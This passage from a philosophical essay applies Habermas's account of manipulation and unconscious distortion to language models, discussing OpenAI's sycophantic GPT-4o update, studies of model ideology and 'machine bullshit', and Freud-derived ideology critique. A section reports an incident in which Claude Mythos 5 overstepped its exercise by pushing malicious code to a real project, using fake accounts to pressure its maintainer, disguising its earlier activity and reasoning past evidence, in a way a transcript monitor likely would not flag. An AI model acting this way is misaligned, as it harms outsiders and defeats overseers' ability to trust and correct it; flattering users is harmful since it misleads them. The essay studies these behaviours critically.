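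The company may sincerely think that it is counting something else. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that OpenAI looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Often it does, just as people return to a good dictionary because it is useful. But the belief also makes a commercial aim and a helpful one look the same, and it is wrong when people come back for flattery. Gross's doctors were in much the same position when the evidence they had read happened to favour their host's drug. OpenAI's first remedy shows how persistent the belief is. The company promised to give more weight to users' *long-term* satisfaction, but this still measures satisfaction, only over a longer period.

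It is harder to say who at OpenAI was self-deceived. The testers trusted their unease and the product managers trusted their figures, but teams can disagree without anyone deceiving themselves. Self-deception would require people who knew of both the unease and the figures and let a wish decide between them. Those who approved the release did know of both, but they trusted the A/B test over a hunch, which most software companies would regard as good practice. An honest misjudgement explains their decision about as well as self-deception does.

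It therefore matters whether OpenAI overruled a vague hunch or colleagues who had named the fault, and the accounts differ. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the release to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

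OpenAI's conduct after it was corrected is better evidence. The company withdrew the update within days, as one would expect after an honest mistake. However, it went back only as far as its March version, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the company's safety researchers had considered nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. The idea lapsed until reports came in months later of how badly some users had fared. Then in October 2025 Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all staff, because the safer model wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

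So the lasting cause is easy to find, since competition for users will push towards pleasing answers next year as well. The condition in doubt is self-deception, and the eight American states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 deny that there was any. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states' complaints present the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. These are allegations, but they have some support from Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI. She said of training chatbots to keep people coming back that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

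The quick withdrawal doesn't rule out these states. Even a company that wanted discreet flattery would withdraw a version so crude that users mocked it. Internal documents could settle the matter if they showed whether staff knew why return rates had risen. Whatever was true in April, it has been harder for OpenAI to deceive itself since 2 May 2025, when it wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

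Habermas also had a way of describing companies that doesn't involve self-deception. Fuchs (2026), in *Reason and Communication*, an essay on his legacy, recalls Habermas's thesis that money and administrative power can replace language as the means of coordinating people. Habermas called this the colonisation of the lifeworld, the shared background of culture and relationships that people rely on when they talk. Fuchs applies the thesis to AI-generated communication and targeted advertising. On this view, a company's growth target can influence a conversation about somebody's marriage even when everyone at the company fully understands the target.

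### The society

The user and the company have wishes, but a society has at most shared convictions, which can amount to ideology in Habermas's sense. Language models would pass on such convictions efficiently if their neutral-sounding answers repeated views that people settled long ago or never discussed.

The best-known evidence that answers carry a worldview comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They avoided political questionnaires, because models' answers to these change with the wording. Instead they worked in two steps:

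1. They asked a model to describe a political figure ("Tell me about Edward Snowden"), with no hint that they were interested in opinions.
2. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

They did this with 19 models and 3,991 people from recent history, using each of the six official UN languages that the model supported. They also labelled each person with the causes he or she stood for or against, to see which causes each model tended to favour.

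Both the language and the maker affected whom a model favoured. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, favoured people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok more than Gemini, which is hard to explain by their owners' politics.

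The method has weaknesses. Each model graded its own description, so a slant in the grading could be mistaken for a slant in the description. The sample overrepresents Western figures, especially Americans. Buyl and colleagues did not look for causes, because companies disclose too little about how they build their models. They also decline to call any model biased, since that would require a neutral position to measure from. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes one of them, Tijl De Bie, as saying that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved".

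The study's title uses "ideology" for any set of beliefs about the proper order of society, so a human rights campaigner and a censor both have one. Habermas uses the word more narrowly, and the study has no evidence on whether the convictions it found justify anyone's power or have escaped discussion. An American model's good opinion of a Hong Kong dissident might be an inherited reflex or a judgement that would stand up to any amount of argument.

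The convictions also may not come from society's texts. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They took seven pairs of small open-weight models from American, French and Chinese developers, gave them short stories about clashes between two countries, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also reversed the roles in each story and asked the opposite question, so that a model that just preferred the first country named would not look partisan.

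Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Post-training then moved six of the seven families in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved furthest, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of China. The pattern is less tidy than the paper's title suggests. With only seven families, a count of six could be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that accounts for the size of the shifts is significant (p = 0.032). Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. Bladon and Bent also concede that the base models may have leanings that a forced choice between two letters doesn't reveal.

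If they are right, much of what looks like society's convictions in the model's output comes from a company's training decisions. The two are not wholly separate, since the people who write and rate sample answers bring their society's convictions to the work. But a conviction that enters the model through a few hundred people is much easier to trace and dispute than one spread through billions of pages.

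Monti approaches the social question through the listeners. He draws on Charles Taylor, who holds that people work out what they want with the help of evaluative words, such as "petty" and "generous", that they get from their community. Suppose a man tells a chatbot about his quarrelsome brother, and it talks about boundaries and self-care, where his grandmother would have talked about loyalty. Neither vocabulary is false. But if millions have such conversations, people may ask less often what they owe a brother, without anyone having argued that they should.

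Monti describes this using the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's concept of "value capture", in which a person with rich or half-formed values enters a setting that offers a simple, explicit version of them, and the simple version takes over. For example, a runner who loved being outdoors ends up running for the number on her watch. Monti thinks that language models can capture values without simplifying them, because the models adapt their vocabulary to each user. He concludes that they create a risk of "linguistic domination". He uses "domination" in the political philosopher Philip Pettit's sense, as the power to interfere in someone's choices without having to take account of that person's interests or ideas.

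Monti reports research in which the values that models express are erratic and vary with the language and the context, which makes it harder for him to claim that their influence is systematic. He replies that the unpredictability adds an arbitrary element to the conversation, and that Pettit defines domination in terms of arbitrary interference. But Pettit calls a master's power arbitrary because the master answers to nobody, however predictable he is. A random choice of words is arbitrary only in the sense of being unpredictable, so it does not dominate anyone.

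His stronger point is that developers can control the vocabulary, for instance through filters, and that the public has no say in how they do it. That is domination in Pettit's sense even if a company never abuses the power, and it does not require anyone to be self-deceived. A government that knowingly tunes a model to its own phrases dominates its citizens at least as much as a company that does so by accident. Self-deception arises only if people later come to use the vocabulary as their own and can no longer easily say what it leaves out.

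Even then, a regularity in the training text is not necessarily ideology. Models write "salt and pepper" far more often than "pepper and salt", and no one's social position depends on the order. They call untreated high blood pressure dangerous because many writers do, and those writers rely on trials that anyone can dispute. Some defaults, such as the generic descriptions of Indian festivals, distort without obviously supporting anyone's power. A regularity is ideological only if the conviction it expresses also helps to justify an unequal distribution of power and has lasted because people did not discuss it openly. The conviction that it is rude to ask what colleagues earn might meet both conditions if a model expressed it to a female employee of a firm that underpaid women.

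The GPT-4o update fits this reading only in part. The raters, the users and the company all seem to have shared the conviction that a good assistant is a supportive one. OpenAI had designed ChatGPT's personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful", and it admitted that such qualities can have unintended side effects. The conviction suits a business that depends on returning customers, and few people would have thought to defend it because few would have challenged it. But once the flattery became obvious, users objected over a single weekend, and OpenAI restored the March version. That version's quieter agreeableness, which reached hundreds of millions of people, fits the reading better because it attracted far less argument.

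## Does trained steering fit unconscious distortion better than manipulation?

Manipulation in Habermas's sense requires a speaker who knows they are only pretending to seek understanding. By OpenAI's account, nobody there set out to make GPT-4o flatter people, but that doesn't necessarily make the flattery unconscious deception. Manipulation and unconscious deception are both forms of strategic action, so an answer that pursues no result is neither. Philosophers and computer scientists outside Habermas's tradition have also described covert influence in ways that don't depend on what the speaker knows.

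### Manipulation that nobody intended

Many definitions of manipulation assume a manipulator with an aim. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A shop that works out when a customer is tired and sends her an offer at that moment fits this definition well. A model that flatters a tired patient fits less well, because targeting seems to require someone with an aim. How much intention manipulation requires is an open question in this literature (Jongepier and Klenk, *Online manipulation*, 2022).

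Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, focuses on what manipulators fail to do rather than what they intend. He argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulation is negligent influence, in which the manipulator doesn't choose a method for its power to show the other person reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he gives the example of people who share fake news to signal which group they belong to. They may not want to deceive anyone, but they choose the story out of loyalty rather than to inform their friends. Klenk used to call this "carelessness" but switched to "indifference" because readers pictured lazy people, whereas a manipulator may plan with great care.

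Klenk also denies, in *(Online) Manipulation*, that manipulation has to be hidden. Someone who sulks until her partner gives in, for example, hides nothing. Habermas would call that open strategic action, so he and Klenk partly mean different things by "manipulation". But Klenk's view better fits the experimental finding that people who noticed a model's political slant shifted about as much as people who didn't. If noticing the slant gives so little protection, concealment can't be the whole problem.

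Preference training favors answers that raters approve of. Raters often approve for good reasons, but training would favor an answer equally if they only liked its tone. On Klenk's view, an answer is therefore suspect to the extent that approval, rather than accuracy, explains it. The verdict can differ between conversations with the same model, because developers can check its algebra but not its advice about a quarrel.

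Klenk's test looks too broad because it would count a nurse who tells a joke before an injection as a manipulator. She chose the joke to distract the patient, not to show him reasons, but few people would call that manipulation. Habermas's scheme leaves her out because the joke doesn't pass for advice. Negligence also implies that somebody owed care and could have taken it. A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings could have chosen another signal. It is much less clear that a model could have been more careful, so the developer may be the negligent party even though the model produced the words.

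In "Manipulative Machines", Jessica Pepp and colleagues try to define manipulation in a way that doesn't require intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a short version of their argument, illustrates the difficulty with a man called Daniel. Another person's behaviour suddenly gives him a strong desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. That person has changed what Daniel wants while bypassing his reasoning, but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues think they can revise the definition so that it includes algorithms and excludes Daniel's case. If they can't, they concede, we may not know what we mean when we call a machine manipulative.

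One possible revision is to ask why the behaviour occurs. The person who upset Daniel would presumably have behaved the same way if he had felt nothing, whereas a flattering reply survives training because replies like it pleased people. Klenk similarly sets accidental influence aside in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*. However, this revision would also cover certain orchids, which resemble female wasps so closely that males try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. Natural selection kept the resemblance because it worked. We can say that these orchids manipulate the wasps, but nobody blames the orchids for it.

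### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on one definition. They separate four features that definitions combine in different ways:

- Incentive: the behaviour increases the reward that the system gets in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. They stress that this is no claim about the system's mind and that designers remain responsible.
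- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what he believes, wants or does. If he knows and agrees, the system is persuading him. If he knows and doesn't agree, it is coercing him.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than he would otherwise have been.

The reassuring reply to the patient who stopped his tablets clearly meets the incentive test if raters like reassurance. But an incentive alone proves little, since a system may never learn to act on it. If the definition dropped intent, a single covert, harmful reply that happened to earn a reward while the system was trying out behaviour in training would count as manipulation, though it looks more like an accident. Carroll and colleagues want intent to pick out reliable behaviour, but they report no agreement on how to measure intent. If the definition dropped harm, a program that arranges maths exercises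 so that pupils learn more would count as manipulative, because it works by changing what pupils believe.

Some definitions they review come close to Habermas's category of unconscious deception. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that someone can manipulate without being aware of an intent to do so, as long as she has an aim and is reckless about how she achieves it. Gross's doctors, who push a company's drug while sincerely denying that the company influences them, could be manipulators in Baron's sense and self-deceived speakers in Habermas's.

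Another idea in the survey makes the condition of success orientation partly testable. Kenton and colleagues describe an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If patients came to dislike reassurance, a paid doctor who wanted them on her drug would try something else, perhaps alarm. Models adapt somewhat within a conversation, since they wrongly agree more often with people who seem unwilling to hear disagreement. Otherwise, their habits stay the same until the company retrains them on new ratings. Carroll and colleagues suspect that repeatedly retraining recommender systems can push them towards manipulative strategies that raise profits, even when each round optimises only short-term results. The system that adapts to get a result may therefore be the whole cycle of release, rating and retraining, and only to a small degree the model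 talking to the patient.

### Indifference to the truth

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" as a technical term for speech made without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose. He may not mislead anyone about the facts, but he does mislead them about what he is up to. This is close to concealed strategic action. Since Frankfurt's examples come from advertising and politics, most of his bullshitters would be manipulators in Habermas's classification.

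Liang and colleagues apply the idea to language models in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). Their Bullshit Index compares the probability a model internally assigns to a statement with whether the model then asserts it. The index is near 0 when the model's assertions follow its probabilities and near 1 when the two are unrelated. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it found probable would also score near 0, as it should, because a consistent liar pays close attention to the truth.

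They also sort bullshit into four forms, all of which could appear in a single reply to the patient with the tablets. "Your body is a remarkable guide" is empty rhetoric. "Many people feel well without medication" is paltering, a true statement that misleads. "Some experts might see it differently" uses weasel words, and "stopping is usually safe" is an unverified claim. On tests that included 2,400 scenarios for 100 AI assistants, preference training made bullshit significantly worse. Letting the model reason before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering. In political contexts, weasel words were the most common form, but this finding is harder to interpret because a model that answers "some people think" may be declining to take sides, which its developer could defend.

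Indifference to truth and self-deception are different faults. Gross's doctor cares whether the drug works and would be upset to learn that her reading had been one-sided, whereas a bullshitter would not care. The index suggests a way of telling the two apart in a model. Suppose researchers estimate the probability that the model gives to "stopping these tablets is safe". If the probability is low and the model still calls stopping sensible, the answer is bullshit or a lie. If the patient's evident hopes raise the probability itself, that looks more like self-deception. If the probability is high whatever the patient hopes, the model is wrong. This is a rough guide, because a probability estimated from a network is not by itself a belief.

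Plain error can also cause systematic steering, and it usually gets too little attention in this discussion. A model that learned an outdated drug dose from old web pages will repeatedly steer users toward that dose. But if it gives up the claim once someone quotes the current leaflet, it has made an honest mistake, like a doctor who misread a trial.

### Five cases

The four conditions give different results for different kinds of steering. Here are five cases:

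- A model that nobody told to please him tells the patient without his tablets that he knows his body best.
- A writing assistant suggests arguments mostly for one side, because its training texts leaned that way.
- A model gives a wrong dose in a confident, well-organised answer.
- A pharmacy chain tells a model to push the chain's own brand and to deny that it has any such instruction.
- An agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks by itself, uses fake accounts to get a programmer to accept malicious code.

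| Case | Success orientation | Appearance of seeking understanding | Self-deception | Lasting cause | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | Partly: it varies with what the user seems to want to hear | Yes, it reads as advice | No good evidence: the model's account omits the cause, but no motive for omitting it has come to light | Yes, the reward for pleasing answers | Indifference to reasons, with a resemblance to unconscious distortion |
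| Slanted writing assistant | No: it leans the same way for everyone | Partly: it looks like help with wording | None in the assistant, which makes no claim about itself | Yes, the texts | Inherited bias, or ideology if the slant shelters power |
| Convincing wrong answer | Only if the model defends the dose against good evidence | Yes | No good evidence | Often for the confident manner, sometimes for the mistake | Error in the content, bullshit in the manner |
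| Sales assistant with a hidden aim | Yes, on the company's behalf | Yes | No: the company knows | Yes, the sales policy | Manipulation |
| Agent with fake accounts | Yes | Yes | Not about its own dishonesty | Probably, training that favours finishing tasks | Manipulation |

The writing assistant is the least strategic of the five, although experiments with planted slants show how well such a tool can move opinions. It doesn't respond to the writer's resistance or address her as a speaker. It finishes her sentence, and she vouches for the result. In Habermas's terms, she raises the claim to truth for an argument that the tool suggested because of texts other people wrote. If a company had planted the slant while presenting the tool as a neutral aid, the company would be manipulating her, but she would see exactly the same suggestions.

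The wrong dose and the confidence with which the model gives it can have different causes. The dose may come from an old web page. The confidence may come from raters who couldn't check doses and rewarded answers that sounded authoritative, as Carroll and colleagues suspected in 2023 and a later experiment by Wen and colleagues made more plausible. A pharmacist who corrects the dose removes the error, but the model's next wrong answer will sound just as confident.

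The sales assistant is an easy case only because the instruction is explicit. Suppose the chain instead trained the model on conversations by its most successful salespeople, without instructing it to favor the brand. The model might then push the brand even though nothing in its prompt mentioned it, and the managers might sincerely say that they had only taught it good service. Habermas's category of unconscious deception would describe those managers well if they had a reason not to look at which salespeople they had picked.

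### The agent and the maintainer

The agent with fake accounts is a real case. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access open, and the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

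In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project whose developers were not part of the exercise. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Incident Report* adds that after being challenged publicly, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes the model telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

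That sentence appeals to a norm, as an honest contributor would. The fake accounts imitated something Habermas cares about even more, a group of independent people who have considered a proposal and support it. In later replays, the model's written reasoning also covered how to disguise the harmful code. An agent that plans a disguise has not mistaken its strategy for honest talk, so its treatment of the maintainer is manipulation.

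Yet the model's reasoning did go wrong elsewhere, because it kept concluding that the maintainer was a simulated character staged for the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how the institute's researchers tested this by replaying the episode without internet access. They let the model resume from a summary of its earlier work, which they edited to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four edits, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With 16 edits, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25.

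Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of argument the model used to call the maintainer simulated that don't support that conclusion. In 90% of its replies, the model cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 17%, it argued in a circle that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. All of these arguments favoured continuing the attack. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that rewards finishing the task, though they had no access to the training process and call their evidence for its role indirect.

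This is better evidence for something like Mele's self-deception than any of the experiments on models' self-reports. The model's conclusion was false, the available evidence pointed the other way, and a bias towards one outcome affected how the model treated that evidence. Some caution is needed, because hacking exercises often do contain staged characters and the researchers had to rely on what the model wrote. The behaviour was not isolated, though. Across 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did, but it also suspected much more often that it was in an alignment test, so its better conduct may not carry over to ordinary use.

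Still, the model was mistaken about whether the maintainer was a real person, not about whether it was being honest with him. Similarly, a swindler who persuades himself that his victims can afford the loss still knows he is deceiving them. Habermas's tree has no place for knowing deception combined with a mistake about the victim, because its lowest branches depend only on whether speakers are mistaken about their own attitude towards the hearer.

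### The best argument for the unconscious branch

Among the five, the flattering answer is the most plausible candidate for unconscious distortion. The user doesn't see the steering, and the model's own account of its answer doesn't reveal it. Unlike ordinary errors, which would vary in direction, flattery consistently favours the user. One can trace it to the raters' judgments and the weights on the reward signals, much as Habermas's analyst traces missed deadlines to a childhood quarrel. The answer also seems sincere, and nobody behind it need be hiding anything.

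Each rival description leaves out part of this. Klenk's indifference describes what the selection of answers lacks but doesn't explain why the answers lean in one direction. The concept of bullshit exactly describes the gap between a model's probabilities and its assertions but doesn't explain how the gap arose. Calling the steering an error suggests that correcting the model would solve the problem, but a model that flatters users will agree with the next user's false statement even after it retracts one.

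Gross infers doctors' self-deception, which nobody has observed, from what doctors prescribe, what they deny and what drug companies spend. If a pattern of conduct, a denial and a known cause are enough to classify doctors' deception as unconscious, a model with all three seems to belong in the same category.

### The best argument against it

Bathroom scales that read two kilos too low meet every point in that description, but nobody would say that they deceive themselves. They mislead their owner without her noticing, always in the same direction, and nothing about them looks insincere. They might even have a history like a model's, if the manufacturer kept the design that buyers returned least often.

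The argument from equal treatment fails for the same reason. We can infer self-deception in a doctor because we know things about doctors apart from their prescribing. A doctor wants to treat her patients well and to think of herself as independent, which gives her a reason to avoid the evidence about her own prescribing. Without these wishes, the same figures would show only that her prescriptions are biased. Nobody has identified a self in the model that has such a reason, or a motive that it could once state and then lost. To cover the model, Habermas's category would have to drop the condition that separates it from neighbouring categories.

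Unlike scales, a model responds to reasons and adjusts to the person it is talking to. It could therefore be success-oriented, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If the model agrees with the patient because it has learned that agreement usually comes next in conversations like his, it is not trying to please him. To show that it pursues his approval as a goal, researchers would have to find that it changes tactics when agreement stops working.

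On present evidence, the objection succeeds for the model alone. Trained flattery is closer to unconscious distortion than to manipulation in Habermas's sense, because it can happen without anyone knowing. But the resemblance is in how the flattery looks and how it came about. Klenk's indifference to reasons more accurately describes what happens in the conversation itself. Habermas's category fits the people around the model better than it fits the model.

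Applying Järviniemi and colleagues' method to the patient's question could change this verdict. Researchers could tell the model, in more and more detail, that this man's blood pressure is dangerous and that reassurance will hurt him. A model that switched to the correction after the first detail would only have been badly informed, but one that kept reassuring him, and kept finding bad arguments that this was balanced medical advice, would be mistaken about its own conduct in the way Habermas's definition requires.

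### Blame, evidence and remedy

The choice of description affects who is to blame. A manipulator is responsible for what she knowingly does, whereas a self-deceived speaker is partly a victim, so a company has a reason to describe its own conduct as unconscious distortion. *Manipulation and the AI Act*, a 2025 paper on chatbots in European law, suggests getting around this either by attributing an intention to a chatbot through the aims of its designers, of the product or of its user, or by relying on foreseeable effects, as the law of negligence does. Under the second approach, sincere ignorance is no defence if the company should have known better.

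Laws differ on whether manipulation or deception must be intentional. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American rules on deceptive trade practices don't require intent either, but courts still treat proof of it as key evidence. So memos that show what staff knew may help the American states that accuse OpenAI of manipulating users, even where the statute doesn't require proof of intent.

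Investigators also need different evidence for each description. Manipulation leaves evidence of a plan, such as an instruction in a prompt, a memo or an agent's written reasoning. Error becomes apparent when somebody supplies the right information, and bullshit when a model's assertions don't match the probabilities it assigns. For unconscious distortion, the speaker's testimony is almost no use as evidence, and investigators need the training history, ideally with versions of the model from before and after the suspected cause.

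The maintainer incident suggests that written reasoning can also fail as evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues report a similar incident in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic found that its monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the reasoning made the attack look legitimate. If models get better at justifying themselves in this way, evidence of a plan will become harder to find in the cases that look most like self-deception.

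The remedies also differ. A company that manipulates has to drop its hidden aim or disclose it, and a regulator can force it to. Error calls for better information. Developers can counter indifference by rewarding accurate answers where they can check accuracy. Where they can't, Carroll and colleagues see some promise in asking people what influence they want, and afterwards whether they approve of how they changed, though they warn that platforms have a conflict of interest here. None of these remedies would be enough for a speaker on the unconscious branch. She sees no aim to disclose, and if someone corrects one of her statements, the same cause will produce another. She would have to recognise that cause in herself, as Habermas's patient does in analysis.

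## What remedy did Habermas propose for unconscious distortion?

Suppose a colleague says to the doctor who enjoys a drug company's hospitality, "You only prescribe that because they fly you to conferences." A manipulator would know the charge was true, and would have to confess, lie or change her ways. But this doctor has deceived herself, so when she examines her conscience, she finds that she wants the best for her patients and takes the remark as an insult.

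### Why accusation fails

The colleague has disputed her sincerity, which she can easily defend because she believes what she tells her patients and would take the drug herself. If he demanded more honesty, she would make the same recommendation with more feeling. She can also fairly reject the charge, because it implies that she knows something she doesn't.

Arguing about the drug gets a little further, but she will cite the articles she has read, and her stake has already influenced which ones she read. According to Gross, open argument about a disputed claim presupposes that the participants can be frank about their own motives. A self-deceived speaker can't be frank about a motive she doesn't see, so her critics can't begin by assuming that she is able to disclose her motives.

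Habermas took a procedure from Freud that replaces accusation with explanation. The critic tries to find out what keeps producing the distortion, instead of asking whether the speaker is honest. He then offers her the explanation as something she might recognise in herself.

### What the analyst and the patient do

Busacchi (2016) notes in *Habermas and Ricoeur's depth hermeneutics* that Habermas said he knew psychoanalysis only from Freud's writings. Habermas also drew on the psychoanalyst Alfred Lorenzer's work on how language breaks down and can be rebuilt. His account is therefore a philosopher's model of therapy, and practising analysts may not recognise all of it.

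Lorenzer's main idea was to treat a symptom as part of a scene with fixed roles. The analyst has understood it when she can match three scenes: one from the patient's daily life, one from the treatment and one from his childhood. With the man who misses only his manager's deadlines, this could go as follows:

1. The man agrees to say whatever comes into his head, however trivial or embarrassing, and the analyst doesn't penalise him for any of it. She notices that he is late only for people who give him orders.
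2. The scene repeats itself with her. Freud called this transference, meaning that a patient directs feelings from childhood at the analyst. She moves an appointment, the man says he doesn't mind, and then he forgets to come. She doesn't react as an offended manager would, so the two of them can look at what happened.
3. She reconstructs the original scene. Her conjecture is that he was furious with his father as a boy and didn't dare to show it. She relies on what he has told her and on what Habermas calls a general interpretation, a standard story of childhood with places for the child, the parents and their typical conflicts. She fills in the places from this man's life.
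4. The man gets back the words he had excluded from the language he shares with others. He can say "I was angry with my father", and also "I was angry when you moved my appointment".
5. He tests the conjecture against his own memory and conduct, and his reflection decides whether it holds.

Step 4 lets the man ask whether his manager has done anything to deserve his anger, and he may conclude that she hasn't.

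The analyst can't shorten the treatment by simply telling the patient the answer. Freud compared giving patients information about their unconscious to handing out menus in a famine. The patient resists the knowledge and needs time to get to know this resistance and overcome it, which Freud called working through. The patient does most of this work, and Kaplon (2008), in *Psychoanalysis in the Writings of Jürgen Habermas*, stresses that Habermas gives the therapist only a supporting role.

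The procedure depends on the idea that insight can free people. In *Knowledge and Human Interests*, Habermas describes an "emancipatory power of reflection", which people experience when they see clearly how they became who they are. He thought that human beings have an interest in this kind of knowledge, just as they do in controlling nature and understanding one another. Psychoanalysis was his only example of a science that pursued it methodically. He believed Freud had misunderstood his own achievement by treating interpretation as a stopgap until neurology and pharmacology could take over.

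Micaloni sees a danger of circularity, since reflection is both the means of the treatment and its result. A patient who could already reflect on his motives would hardly need an analyst. Gross wasn't replying to Micaloni, but he has a good answer. The analyst works with whatever rationality the patient still has, which can be as little as the ability to notice a contradiction. The man with the deadlines can see that "I didn't mind" fits badly with forgetting the appointment, even if he doesn't know why he forgot.

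Habermas held that an interpretation is confirmed only when the patient accepts it as knowledge about himself and can continue his life story from where it had broken off. The patient's yes or no doesn't settle the matter, because a yes may be mere politeness and a no may come from resistance. Freud looked for indirect signs, such as new memories that fitted the conjecture. If the man remembers nothing new and keeps missing deadlines for years, Habermas allows that either the interpretation was wrong or it was right but the resistance was too strong. Because the analyst can always choose the second explanation, the interpretation is hard to refute.

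### The same procedure for a society

If a firm's staff think it rude to mention salaries, and so never notice that it underpays women, their conviction is something like a symptom. Critique of ideology tries to explain such a conviction to the people who hold it, so that they can judge whether to keep it.

In an introduction that he added to *Theory and Practice* in 1971, Habermas divided this work into three tasks, each with its own standard of success:

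| Task | Standard | Who judges | In the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a theory | Truth | Researchers, in scientific argument | A critic proposes that the custom persists because it hides unequal pay, and supports this with payroll records from similar firms |
| Enlightenment | Insight that people recognise as their own | The people whom the theory describes | The staff discuss the proposal without fear of losing their jobs and compare it with their own experience |
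| Political action | Prudence | The people who will bear the risks | The staff decide whether to negotiate, sue, strike or leave things as they are |

He kept the tasks apart for a political reason. The Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács had given the Communist Party authority over all three, so the party could declare its theory true, declare that the workers' real consciousness agreed with it, and send them into battle on that basis. Under Habermas's division, having a good theory doesn't entitle anyone to tell the staff to strike. If they understand and accept the explanation but still don't want to strike, the critic can't demand it of them. If they reject it after a free discussion, the critic has to consider that he may be wrong about them, even if he is right about firms in general.

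In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973) Habermas suggested how a critic could arrive at a proposal. The critic asks which rules people would have agreed on if they had discussed them with adequate knowledge and without pressure, and compares these with the rules they live under. In the firm, the staff would hardly have agreed to a ban on comparing salaries if they had known what the comparison would show. The critic's answer is a guess about a discussion that never took place, and only a real discussion can test it.

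### Who appoints the doctor?

Hans-Georg Gadamer objected that critics of society, unlike analysts, have no patients. A person goes to an analyst because he knows that something is wrong, and so accepts the analyst's authority during treatment. Outside treatment, the analyst is one citizen among others. If she treats other dinner guests' remarks as symptoms, she spoils the evening, and they have every right to avoid her. Gadamer asked what entitles a critic to diagnose a whole society when its members could just as well say that he is the one who is deluded.

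Habermas replied by restricting the model to the relation between critics and the people they hope to enlighten, who must be free to take part or stay away. The model does not cover opponents, such as a union and the firm's owners it bargains with. Their interests conflict, and it would be absurd and insulting for the union to regard the owners as its patients. Habermas also conceded that critics can't help claiming to see more than the people they address, but he called this superiority a fiction that needs correcting, because "in a process of enlightenment there can only be participants".

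These replies rule out compulsory treatment but don't explain how treatment begins. The staff of the firm are content, so they won't seek it. Someone has to raise the subject unasked, and then Gadamer's complaint applies in full. The critic can only tell the others that they are free to show him he is mistaken.

Gadamer's more general point was that nobody, including the critic, can step outside the traditions that formed him. Habermas accepted this but denied that it puts traditions beyond criticism. People can examine the beliefs they inherit, and a belief that survives examination no longer has the same hold on them as an unquestioned one. Gross builds this concession into his definition of emancipation, which is freedom from one illusion or another and never includes the belief that one has no illusions left.

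### Patients who feel well

The American philosopher Thomas McCarthy, who translated Habermas and worked with him, attacked the comparison in more detail. In Gross's summary, McCarthy lists what a successful analysis requires. The patient's suffering has to last long enough to keep him in treatment. He resists the knowledge that would cure him, and he works through this resistance over years, in transference. McCarthy finds no precise equivalent of any of these in a society.

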